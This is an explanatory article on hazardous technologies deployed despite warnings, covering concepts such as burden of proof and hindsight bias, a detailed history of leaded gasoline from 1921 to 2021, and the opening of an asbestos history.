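# Historical cases of hazardous technologies deployed despite known warnings

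## What it means to deploy a technology despite a warning

Companies and governments have repeatedly put technologies into use after someone competent had warned of the danger. Oil companies sold leaded gasoline for most of a century. Manufacturers used asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fiber, long after inspectors had described what its dust does to lungs. The sedative thalidomide, the drugs Vioxx and OxyContin, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer) have similar histories, though the warnings varied widely in timing and quality. In July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test, after its own physicists had asked whether such an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In other cases, the people in charge delayed, limited or abandoned a technology that they had a strong incentive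 to use.

People concerned with artificial intelligence cite these cases to argue that frontier AI developers would release a dangerous system even after a credible warning. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Clarke and Eddy, two veterans of the White House National Security Council, make a looser comparison between past warnings that went unheeded and present-day warnings about AI, malware and bio-hacking. How far the old cases bear on AI companies is a separate question, and the answer depends on what happened in each case.

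### The terms

An early warning is a credible statement, made before or during use, that a technology may cause serious harm, with reasons that others could have checked at the time. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, opens with an example. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles were sharp and jagged, like glass, under a microscope. Her report counts as an early warning, unlike a bare premonition, because anyone with a microscope could have checked the particles. A safety signal is data from trials, reports or operation suggesting that a product already in use causes a harm, such as a run of heart attacks among patients taking a new drug. Unlike an early warning, it can exist before anyone has said anything about the danger.

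Deployment means putting a technology into real use, by sale, release or operation, where it can harm people outside a test. A company deploys a drug when it sells it through pharmacies, but not when it gives it to volunteers in a trial. The Trinity explosion was called a test, but it counts as a deployment because it would have killed people who weren't involved if it had ignited the atmosphere.

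Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. It can be hours, as with cholera, or decades, as with asbestos. When latency is long, many people have already taken in the dose that will make them ill by the time the first victims appear, and a ban can no longer help them. The European Environment Agency compares this to a pipeline.

An externality is a harm or expense that falls on people other than those who make a decision and profit from it. For example, a manufacturer profits from selling an asbestos board this year, but the carpenter who saws it falls ill decades later, and his family and the health service bear the expense. David Gee, who started the *Late lessons* project, argues in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* that companies have paid few of the costs of the harm they did, except where victims won compensation, and that insurance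 may have covered much of that compensation.

The burden of proof determines whether a product's maker must show that it is safe or its critics must show that it is harmful. A legislature can set a different standard of proof for each side. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that Sweden's 1973 chemical law required manufacturers to show safety beyond all reasonable doubt, while regulators could act on a scientific suspicion of risk.

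Where no law settles the matter, ordinary statistical practice tends to put the burden of proof on the critic. Researchers assume that a chemical has no effect, and abandon that assumption only if chance alone would produce so strong a result less than (typically) one time in 20. This guards against false alarms, but researchers have traditionally taken much less care to avoid missing real effects, which is more likely in smaller studies. If a disease strikes one worker in 1,000 and a chemical doubles the rate, we would expect one case among 500 exposed workers instead of half a case. No statistical test can tell those apart, so the study would report no effect even though the chemical had doubled the risk.

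A false negative is a real hazard that decision-makers treated as safe, so nobody acted in time. Asbestos was a false negative for decades. A regulatory false positive is a restriction that a government imposed on a suspected hazard that later evidence showed, with high confidence, did not exist. In 1976 the US government acted against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and its measures led to some deaths.

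Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 alleged cases of needless regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent on a scale borrowed from climate science) that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met both conditions: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to involve real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of the count, arguing that its criteria labeled highly uncertain risks as "real" where nobody had shown any harm.

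Part of this dispute comes from the definitions. Establishing a false positive requires good evidence that harm is absent, which is much harder to get than the evidence of harm needed to establish a false negative. So the count of four false positives is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often regulators overreact.

### How much was known

"They knew" is the charge that comes up most in these histories, and it can mean at least four different things.

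1. The harm was established. By the European Environment Agency's dating, this has been true of asbestos since 1965: both the diseases and their likelihood were known. "They knew" then means that whoever went on selling it could expect people to die of it.
2. There were good grounds for concern but no measurements. When senior public health scientists warned about leaded gasoline in 1925, lead was an old and familiar poison, but nobody had measured what years of exhaust from millions of cars would do to a population. Here "they knew" means that they had a reason to find out.
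3. A related harm was known, but not the one that followed. Before 1959 it was no secret that asbestos dust damaged lungs. That it also caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs, was still a surprise to come. "They knew" is true of the first disease and false of the second.
4. A disaster was a calculated possibility. Before the Trinity test nobody had ever seen an atmosphere burn, so there were no victims to count and no trial to run, only theory. "They knew" means that they had identified the danger and had an answer they trusted. What remains to argue about is whether the calculation deserved that trust, and who was entitled to accept whatever chance was left.

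Blame depends on how well the harm was established. A company that sells a product with an established harm has accepted that other people will be injured. A company that has good grounds to suspect harm but no measurements is less clearly at fault, though it can be nearly as bad if it avoids measuring on purpose. The same is true of governments. British officials identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in 1986. They relied partly on the assurance that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that they did. According to the European Environment Agency, the government repeatedly cited a lack of evidence when nobody had been looking for any. A lack of data is a weak defense for decision-makers who could have collected it cheaply.

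The third situation is harder to judge because it depends on how much one known harm should have made people suspect another. The agency's evidence suggests it should have made them suspect another quite strongly. With sulfur dioxide, radiation, benzene, asbestos, PCBs (a group of industrial chemicals) and tributyltin (a ship paint ingredient), people noticed quick, obvious injuries first and slower ones later, sometimes many decades later. But a lack of early injuries is poor evidence that a technology is safe, since CFCs and BSE caused no quick injuries for people to notice.

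The agency has its own classification, which much of the literature on precaution uses. "Risk" means that people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. "Uncertainty" means that they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, as with antibiotics in animal feed and the resistant bacteria they breed. "Ignorance" means that they do not know all the outcomes, as with CFCs and the ozone layer before 1974. Established harms fit under risk, and suspected but unmeasured ones mostly fit under uncertainty. An unforeseen second disease belongs under ignorance, even though the people handling the substance may have felt well informed about it. The question of whether the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere does not fit well in any category, because the physicists could name the outcome exactly, but any probability they gave it came from the same theory whose correctness was in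 doubt.

A technology can also be in two of the four positions at once, as asbestos was in the 1950s, and it can move from one to another within a few years. Saying that "they knew" also requires care about who "they" were. The agency separates institutional ignorance, where the relevant information exists in society but the people deciding don't have it, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. It found institutional ignorance in most of its cases. Similarly, a large company's laboratory can have a result that never reaches the board. A claim that a company knew is therefore of little use unless it specifies who knew, when they knew, and which document shows it.

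### Hindsight

People have to reconstruct all of this afterwards, when they already know the outcome. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* defines hindsight bias as the tendency to exaggerate afterwards how much one knew in advance about an outcome, and describes it as pervasive and robust. The size of the bias varies. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of the actual outcome at about 61 percent on average when judging with hindsight and about 50 percent when judging from foresight. One group judged with hindsight first and put the likelihood at about 59 percent, then lowered it to 49 percent when asked to judge as if they did not know the outcome.

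The distortion is real but moderate, and participants could correct for it when asked. It might make an outcome that could have gone either way seem likely, but it could not make a complete surprise seem inevitable. It also does not change what a factory inspector wrote in 1898.

*Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that participants rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning how they turned out, which is the opposite of the expected hindsight bias. Their memory of their own earlier expectations, however, did shift toward the outcome. The memory result is probably the important one for these histories, because so much of the evidence is testimony that witnesses gave years later. An engineer who says in court that he had always been worried may sincerely misremember what he thought at the time, so dated memos and letters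 are better evidence.

Hindsight also inflates a warning by making us forget how weak it looked to others. In September 1854 the London physician John Snow asked the authorities to disable a public water pump on Broad Street, because almost all of the 83 people he had traced who had died of cholera nearby had drunk from it. They took the handle off the next day. The decision was harder than it looks now, because most of the relevant scientists thought that cholera spread through bad air, the Royal College of Physicians had called Snow's theory "untenable", and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the bacterium until 1884. It was still a good decision given what people knew then, since removing the handle needlessly would have annoyed some residents by making them walk further for water, while wrongly leaving it on would have led to more deaths. It seems fair to judge the later cases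 the same way, by what the deciders could have checked and what would have happened if they were wrong in either direction.

### Questions to put to each case

Five questions make the cases comparable: who warned and on what evidence, who decided to deploy the technology, who gained from its use, who was harmed, and what ended the use. The evidence behind the warning shows which sense of "they knew" applies. Knowing who decided settles whose knowledge counts. Comparing those who gained with those who were harmed shows how much of the harm was an externality. The reason the use ended shows whether the warning itself had any effect, or whether the use stopped only when the deaths became too many to deny, a court stepped in, or a substitute became cheap.

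These are close to the questions behind the two *Late lessons* volumes, the largest collection of such histories. The European Environment Agency, which the European Community set up in 1993 to supply governments with environmental information, commissioned 14 case studies for the first volume. They run from the first reports of radiation injuries in 1896 to the end of the twentieth century. Each author had to answer four questions: when the first credible scientific early warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do about it, what costs and benefits followed and for whom, and what future decision-makers could learn. The editors wanted conclusions based on "the spirit of the times", not hindsight. The question about costs and benefits was the hardest to answer, partly because most of the authors were technical experts and not economists.

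The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) extended the project to subjects such as lead in gasoline, mercury and tobacco smoke, and to newer, more contested ones such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. Contributors worked from seven structuring questions, and experts in each field reviewed the chapters. CHE, a network on health and the environment, held a call about the project, and slides from the call (CHE, 2013) add a useful question to the original four: where did the knowledge behind the warning come from, and what arguments did people make with it?

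The agency chose authors with inside knowledge of their subjects, and says so in the first volume. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, co-author of the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. Such authors know which documents exist and what the arguments were at the time, but some were parties to the disputes they describe, so their accounts need checking against other sources, especially on questions of motive. Most of the cases are false negatives (five of the 34 in the two volumes describe precautionary action), so the collection cannot by itself show how often warnings go unheeded. It has chapters on leaded gasoline, asbestos and CFCs, but none on thalidomide, Vioxx, OxyContin, the 737 MAX or the Trinity test.

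## Leaded gasoline, from the warnings of the 1920s to the last pump in 2021

Drivers could buy leaded gasoline for 98 years. General Motors first put it on sale in February 1923, and filling stations in Algeria sold the last of it in July 2021. Scientists had warned the company and the US government before the first sale. Everyone involved already knew that lead was a poison, but they argued over how much would reach the public and whether that amount could hurt anyone.

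### Engine knock and the two ways to stop it

In a gasoline engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark ignites it. Higher compression gets more work from each gallon. In the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, said that ordinary cars used about 5 percent of the energy in their gasoline, while aircraft engines at full load could reach 30 percent. But when engineers raised the compression in cars, he explained, the mixture burned 60 or 70 times faster than normal and the engine made a rattling sound called knock. Knock could damage an engine, and it made drivers think something was broken.

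Kettering's assistant Thomas Midgley, who later invented CFCs, spent five years looking for an additive that would stop engine knock. Iodine, aniline and selenium all worked, but iodine was expensive and corrosive, and the other two smelled terrible. On December 9, 1921, he tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, and two or three grams in a gallon of gasoline stopped the knock in his test engine. In a hot cylinder the compound breaks down into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the chemical reactions that make unburned fuel explode on its own. The particles also caked onto the spark plugs, so the company's chemists added compounds of bromine and chlorine that carried the lead out through the exhaust and into the street.

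Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, also stops knock, and the General Motors researchers knew it. Two months before the discovery of tetraethyl lead, Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton, Ohio, to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol, as Kovarik (1994) recounts in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. Midgley's colleague Thomas Boyd had doubts about supply and calculated that replacing all gasoline with alcohol would take 46 percent of the country's foodstuffs. Alcohol made from straw and cornstalks would avoid this, but it cost about $2 a gallon. Prohibition made alcohol hard to get even for experiments.

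These were real obstacles, but Boyd's figure was for replacing gasoline altogether. A blend of 10 to 20 percent alcohol was enough to stop knock, and by the same arithmetic, making that much alcohol would have taken less than a tenth of the food supply. Producers would still have had to increase their output of industrial alcohol several times over, since it equaled less than 4 percent of fuel demand.

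The case for lead was mostly about money. A penny's worth treated a gallon of gasoline. According to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005), Midgley estimated in 1923 that the company could capture 20 percent of the gasoline market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Frank Howard, a patent attorney who became a Standard Oil executive, had already written that any oil producer with exclusive rights to an antiknock fuel "could absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market". No company could expect such control over ethanol, because any distiller could make it.

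In August 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive. DuPont, a chemical company that owned about a third of General Motors, made most of it. The name "Ethyl" conveniently left out the word "lead". Kettering had at first seen lead as a stopgap that would bring high-compression engines into use before oil ran out and drivers switched to alcohol. Kovarik argues that the companies dropped this plan when oil proved plentiful and lead profitable. That seems plausible, although the laboratory notebooks and the Ethyl Corporation's board minutes are missing from the archives.

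### The warnings

In October 1922, William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to the US Public Health Service that tetraethyl lead in gasoline was a "serious menace to the public health", because lead oxide dust would probably hang close to the ground on busy roads. In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked Pierre du Pont, the chairman of General Motors, whether the company had considered the effects on the public, and pointed out that lead accumulates in the body from tiny daily doses. Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has been taken" (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). He was nevertheless confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Sales began about a month later.

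Anyone could have tested the reason Clark gave by measuring dust beside a road. General Motors did not, but it knew that the question needed research. In March 1922, months before Clark's letter, it had asked Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on war gases, to study the additive. Henderson answered that he would want more freedom than the company was offering. He later said he believed that other experts had received the same request and given much the same answer, and that the company then let the matter drop. The companies still had no measurements when other warnings came privately, including one from the chemist Charles Kraus, who had worked with tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison".

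The first people to die were the workers who made the concentrated additive, tetraethyl lead, which passes through the skin and attacks the brain. At DuPont's plant in New Jersey, so many men hallucinated insects that workers called it the "house of butterflies". Men died there and at General Motors' laboratory in Dayton from 1923 on. Few outsiders noticed until late October 1924, when five workers from Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, died within a week, some of them in straitjackets. A plant supervisor suggested that overwork had driven them insane. Midgley poured the fluid over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the men for ignoring instructions.

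Nobody kept a full count. In May 1925, Henderson put the deaths at between 11 and 15, while Kovarik's figures for the three sites add up to at least 19. That year, Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labor organization, added up the companies' own statements and got 149 poisonings.

These deaths did not prove that exhaust was dangerous, since drivers would never be exposed to the concentrated fluid. General Motors had paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, under a contract that gave the company a great deal of control. Needleman and Gee report that the bureau's staff had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters, and had to submit drafts for "comments, criticism and approval". The bureau published its findings the day after the fifth Bayway death, and described the danger of lead building up in the streets as "seemingly remote". Critics replied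 that it had used too few animals for too short a time. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, added that good ventilation had kept dust from collecting in the cages. The bureau's own researcher later reported that the dust in his test chamber was 10 percent lead.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. New York State's health commissioner said the state had forbidden the concentrated fluid but still allowed the diluted gasoline under restrictions. On May 5, 1925, the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, 15 days before a conference that the Surgeon General had called.

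### The conference and the committee

More than 100 people met in Washington on May 20, 1925. Cumming opened by admitting that no federal law let him restrict tetraethyl lead even if it proved harmful. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had that power if gasoline were a food.

Henderson also estimated how much lead came out of an exhaust with each liter of carbon monoxide, and he had measured the carbon monoxide in New York's streets. From these figures, he calculated that if all the lead in the fuel came out of the exhaust, someone who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead. The toxicologists thought that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that leading all American gasoline would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. He wasn't certain that this would poison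 anyone, but thought that somebody should first prove that it would not. By the early 1970s, cars were emitting four times Aub's figure.

Hamilton said she knew of no lead trade that employers had made entirely safe, even under medical supervision, and asked how anyone would control the whole country. She urged the chemists to find something else. The month before, Midgley had told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Kettering conceded at the conference that alcohols prevented knock, but said his researchers could not get the same result in most ordinary gasoline. Yet according to a Commerce Department report from the previous week, two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends. The conference never examined the alternatives, although Cumming had expected to spend days on them.

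Some of the public health officials saw no cause for alarm. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, had interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the fluid for an average of 11 months. Only nine had been ill, and none of their illnesses seemed related to either substance. This evidence was weak, because lead poisoning develops slowly and Henderson thought that few ordinary doctors would recognize a mild case, but it came from people who had been exposed, while the critics relied largely on calculations and their experience of other lead trades. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" and said that the companies could not give it up just because of fears. Burnham replied that it had been no gift of God to the men it killed.

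The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee, which had about seven months to do its work. For the committee, Public Health Service doctors examined 252 men in Ohio, in five groups that included garage workers, filling station attendants and drivers. The control group was 36 drivers for the city of Dayton who used unleaded gasoline. The doctors found some stippling, a speckling of the red blood cells that lead can cause, but no obvious lead poisoning. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* points out that they had no test for lead in blood.

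The committee also needed an estimate of how much lead the public would breathe. An Ethyl Corporation test suggested that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine, and one member used it to derive a "very tentative" figure of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air. In 1977 the air in Philadelphia contained between 1.3 and 1.6 micrograms, at least 65 times as much. Growth in traffic accounts for part of the gap, but the estimate was also wrong in principle, because lead cannot keep building up inside an engine indefinitely.

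In January 1926 the seven members reported that there were "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) acknowledged that they had studied only a small number of men for a short time. They wrote that wider use might create different conditions and that longer exposure might lead to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They asked for public money to continue the investigation, which they said must not lapse.

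The Public Health Service recommended a limit on lead in gasoline and the Ethyl Corporation accepted it, but no binding regulation followed. For about the next 40 years, industry paid for nearly all the research on tetraethyl lead. The committee's conclusion was defensible as a temporary one, given what it had seen. The serious failure came afterwards, when the government treated that conclusion as permanent and did not do the work that the committee had made a condition of its advice.

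Ethanol didn't recover either. Navy tests in 1933 found a 20 percent alcohol blend almost exactly equivalent to leaded gasoline, but the Navy never published the results. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticizing Ethyl gasoline, which it described as entirely safe. A Midwestern alcohol blend called Agrol reached 2,000 service stations in the 1930s but failed by 1939, partly because it cost dealers an extra penny a gallon to handle. Ethanol might have lost to lead even in fair competition, but the Ethyl Corporation competed unfairly, refusing to supply dealers who used alcohol in their other fuels until it lost an antitrust case.

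### Kehoe's rule and his control groups

Robert Kehoe, a young toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati, had spoken for the industry at the conference. He promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline "from that moment". Until then, he said, they should not discard something so useful on the basis of opinions. Kehoe's rule, that there should be no restriction until someone has shown harm, puts the burden of proof on the critics. M. de M. Touart, a doctor who had treated some of the poisoned workers, proposed the reverse, that the companies keep the product off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

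Kehoe had said that evidence of harm would end the sales. This rule might have worked if independent researchers had looked for harm, but they mostly lacked the money to do so. The companies set up a laboratory for Kehoe in Cincinnati, and he also became the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He was now in charge of nearly all the research that might find evidence of harm.

Kehoe defended leaded gasoline with four claims: people naturally absorb lead, the body can cope with it, lead is harmless below some threshold, and the public was far below it. To find the threshold, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years. He arrived at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood in adults (60 in children), the level at which a doctor would notice symptoms. Doctors used these figures for decades.

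The first step depended on his control groups. For the 1925 conference, Kehoe had tested unemployed men in Columbus, Ohio, where he believed nobody had sold Ethyl gasoline, and found lead in every man whose results he had. David Edsall of Harvard said the conference would have to disregard the work because normal people did not excrete lead. Aub had examined the bones of 26 people after amputations and found no lead in 19 of them. Kehoe may have been closer to the truth than his critics on this point, since later and more sensitive methods found lead in everyone, but he wrongly concluded that its presence was natural.

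Kehoe repeated the mistake of using control groups that were themselves exposed to lead. In Dayton he compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant who did not handle it but breathed the same air. When critics objected, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in both the villagers and their dishes. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, notes that Mexican tableware was a well-known source of lead and that Kehoe dismissed the finding. Such comparisons make the difference between the groups look small and their shared lead level look normal.

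### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes in meteorites to date the Earth, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, and once he could measure very small amounts of lead, he looked for samples that were older than industry or far away from it. He used ice cores from Greenland, mummies from before the Iron Age and tuna from deep in the Pacific. Slices of the ice could be dated, so he could trace the rise of lead in the atmosphere.

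Kehoe had called modern lead levels "normal", and readers had taken this to mean natural. In a paper published in 1965, Patterson wrote that they were merely typical. Needleman puts the lead in modern bodies at 100 times the pre-industrial level, while Needleman and Gee put it at 600 times. Either figure contradicts the claim that people had always lived with this much lead. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and recommended that the journal print it so that others could demolish it.

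Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart before a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased since 1937, despite the growth in traffic. Needleman later pointed out that the early measurements had come disproportionately from industrial sites. Patterson told the senators that natural processes recycled about 10,000 tons of lead a year, while people emitted millions. By his own account, the Ethyl Corporation had tried to buy him with research money. After he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

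Patterson had shown that the exposure was unnatural. He suspected that it was harming people, but his measurements of lead in ice and tuna could not show that. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and pediatrician, looked for harm in children who seemed healthy. Blood lead mainly reflects recent exposure, so he collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 schoolchildren near Boston. He and his colleagues then tested 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels in detail. The high-lead children scored nearly 5 IQ points lower on average after the researchers adjusted for differences between their families. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, also rated children with more lead as more distractible and less organized.

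The IQ difference, which the industry called small, is small for a single child but greatly changes how many children have very low or very high scores. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of children score below 70. If the mean falls to 95, about 4.8 percent score below 70, and the share scoring above 130 falls from 2.3 to about 1 percent.

A stronger objection was that Needleman's study did not assign lead exposure at random. Poorer children tend to have both more lead and lower scores, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of poverty. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a law firm that represented the Ethyl Corporation prompted a second investigation in 1991. Both investigations cleared him, according to Kovarik. Researchers in other countries found similar effects,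 which is a better reason to believe the result. Needleman is also an author of two of the main accounts of this history, so their description of the industry's conduct comes partly from someone involved in the dispute.

### How the United States phased it out

The US phase-out was already under way when Needleman published the tooth study in 1979. It had begun because new cars needed unleaded fuel. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars to cut several exhaust gases by 90 percent, and General Motors planned to meet the standard with catalytic converters, which contain platinum that lead ruins. General Motors had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962 and no longer had a reason to defend the additive.

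The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate rule to protect health, partly because lead would return if someone found a substitute for platinum. In 1973, when the average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead, the agency ordered refiners to cut their average to 1.7 grams in 1975 and 0.5 grams by 1979. The industry claimed in an advertisement that the change would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000.

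The Ethyl Corporation and DuPont sued, arguing that nobody had shown that lead from the air had poisoned anyone. A panel of judges agreed in 1974 and threw out the regulation as "arbitrary and capricious". In 1976, half a century after the Washington conference, the full appeals court reversed the decision and rejected Kehoe's rule. It held that the Clean Air Act was a precautionary law and that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before acting.

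The phase-out then produced the evidence that the industry had always asked for. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Kehoe had maintained that people took in perhaps 20 times as much lead from food and drink as from air. If gasoline had mattered that little, halving its lead should have barely changed blood lead. Other causes, such as the decline of lead solder in food cans, may explain part of the fall but seem unlikely to explain most of it. Among children under six, average blood lead fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

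In 1985 the EPA published a cost-benefit analysis of cutting the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. It estimated the cost to refiners at $608 million for 1986. Against this it set the following benefits for the same year:

| Benefit | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less engine maintenance | 914 |
| Children's health and schooling | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
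| Lower blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |

The agency did not rely on the last line in its decision because the research on blood pressure was new. Without it, the benefits were still about three times the costs, and nearly half of those benefits came from engines lasting longer. The analysis counted only part of the damage to children, mainly the costs of medical care and extra teaching. The 0.1 gram limit took effect in January 1986, and Congress's ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles followed in 1996.

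### The last markets

Sales continued longest in poorer countries. In 1996 the World Bank recommended a worldwide phase-out and estimated that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching. By then the main supplier was Octel, which manufactured in northwest England and renamed itself Innospec in 2006. Its market shrank each time a government banned leaded fuel, and it paid bribes to slow the decline. In 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in American and British courts to corruption involving officials in Iraq and Indonesia, and agreed to pay about $40 million. It had also paid to ensure that a rival additive failed a field test in Iraq. British courts later convicted four of its former executives and managers.

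Algeria was the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, and it stopped in July 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme, which had campaigned for a worldwide phase-out since 2002, announced that August that the phase-out was complete.

### How much damage it did

No one can count the victims directly, because a child who loses a few IQ points looks like any other child. Researchers instead combine estimates of past blood lead with estimates of how much each microgram lowers IQ. In 2022, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person, and that more than 170 million of them had blood lead above 5 micrograms per deciliter as children. National blood surveys only began in 1976, so for older people they inferred childhood exposure from how much leaded gasoline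 the country was burning. Their total also includes lead from paint and pipes, though gasoline probably accounts for most of it.

Estimates of deaths vary more. Lead raises blood pressure and contributes to heart disease. The Global Burden of Disease project attributed about 900,000 deaths to lead worldwide in 2019. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, two World Bank economists, put lead-related deaths from heart disease and stroke alone at 5.5 million for the same year, with a range from 2.3 to 8.3 million. Their figure is higher mainly because they counted ways lead damages the heart other than through blood pressure. Both figures cover all sources of lead, and nobody can reliably separate the share that came from gasoline. The United Nations' figure of 1.2 million premature deaths avoided each year by the phase-out comes from a model with similar weaknesses. Estimates of the death toll could therefore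 be several times too high or too low. The evidence for the loss of intelligence is stronger, because many studies have followed children from infancy and found it.

Small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. The usual grade for piston engines contains up to about 2 grams of lead per gallon, nearly as much as car gasoline did at its peak, and burning it is now the largest source of lead in American air. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that these emissions endanger public health, which obliged it to start writing rules. The Federal Aviation Administration approved an unleaded replacement for most piston aircraft in 2022, and the agency and the industry aim to eliminate leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030. However, a 2024 law requires airports that sold leaded fuel to keep selling it until then, unless they offer an approved unleaded fuel that works in nearly all piston aircraft.

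## Asbestos: a century of recorded warnings

Asbestos killed people in ways that doctors could recognize and count, whereas leaded gasoline harmed most people too slightly for anyone to identify them as victims. British factory inspectors published a warning about asbestos in 1898, yet worldwide sales did not peak until 1980, according to Taenzer's *Asbestos*.

### The mineral and its diseases

Asbestos is the commercial name for six fibrous minerals. The fibers don't burn, they resist acid, and they conduct heat poorly. Manufacturers can spin them into cloth or mix them into cement. Large-scale mining began in Quebec in 1879, and within 20 years companies had developed more than 100 asbestos products, many of them valuable. Asbestos insulated boilers and lined brakes, and by a 1919 estimate it could have saved 95 percent of the 2,216 people who died in theater fires in the 1870s and 1880s.

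Handling asbestos splits its fibers lengthwise into finer ones, thin enough to travel deep into the lungs. Scavenger cells normally swallow dust and clear it away, but they can't swallow a fiber much longer than themselves. Instead they leak substances that inflame the tissue around them. This can lead to asbestosis, a disease in which scar tissue replaces the air sacs over many years and the person becomes short of breath. The fibers and the inflammation can also damage DNA and cause lung cancer. Some fibers reach the lining of the lungs or abdomen, where they can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year of diagnosis.

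Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, put the average delay between first exposure and illness at 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and about 40 years for mesothelioma. Asbestosis and lung cancer usually follow ten or more years of breathing the dust, but a few months can cause mesothelioma. In one study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50.

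### Warnings about scarred lungs, 1898 to 1930

Lucy Deane, the inspector who reported the jagged particles in 1898, had visited an asbestos works with her superior, Adelaide Anderson, and found no ventilation. Deane also warned against judging a trade by the old workers who seemed to thrive in it, as company doctors went on doing into the 1950s. Every unhealthy trade has some, she wrote, but they are the survivors, and only comparative death rates could show what had happened to the rest. She had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect those figures.

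The warning was easy to miss. Bartrip (1998) points out in *Too little, too late* that asbestos was one of four dusty trades the women inspectors discussed that year, and that Anderson's remarks on it the following year filled fewer than six lines of a 536-page report.

In 1906 Montague Murray, a London physician, told a government inquiry into industrial diseases about a patient who had died of scarred lungs after 14 years in an asbestos factory. The man had said that ten people worked in the carding room when he started, and that the other nine had all died at around age 30. Murray had only the patient's word for this. He also said he had heard that factories now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked whether the nine workers had died, though it would have been easy to do so. In the same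 year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles.

The British Factory Department looked into asbestos again in 1917 and found no new evidence against it. By 1918, American and Canadian insurance companies were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Much the same evidence was enough for the insurers, perhaps because they would have to pay the claims if they underestimated the risk.

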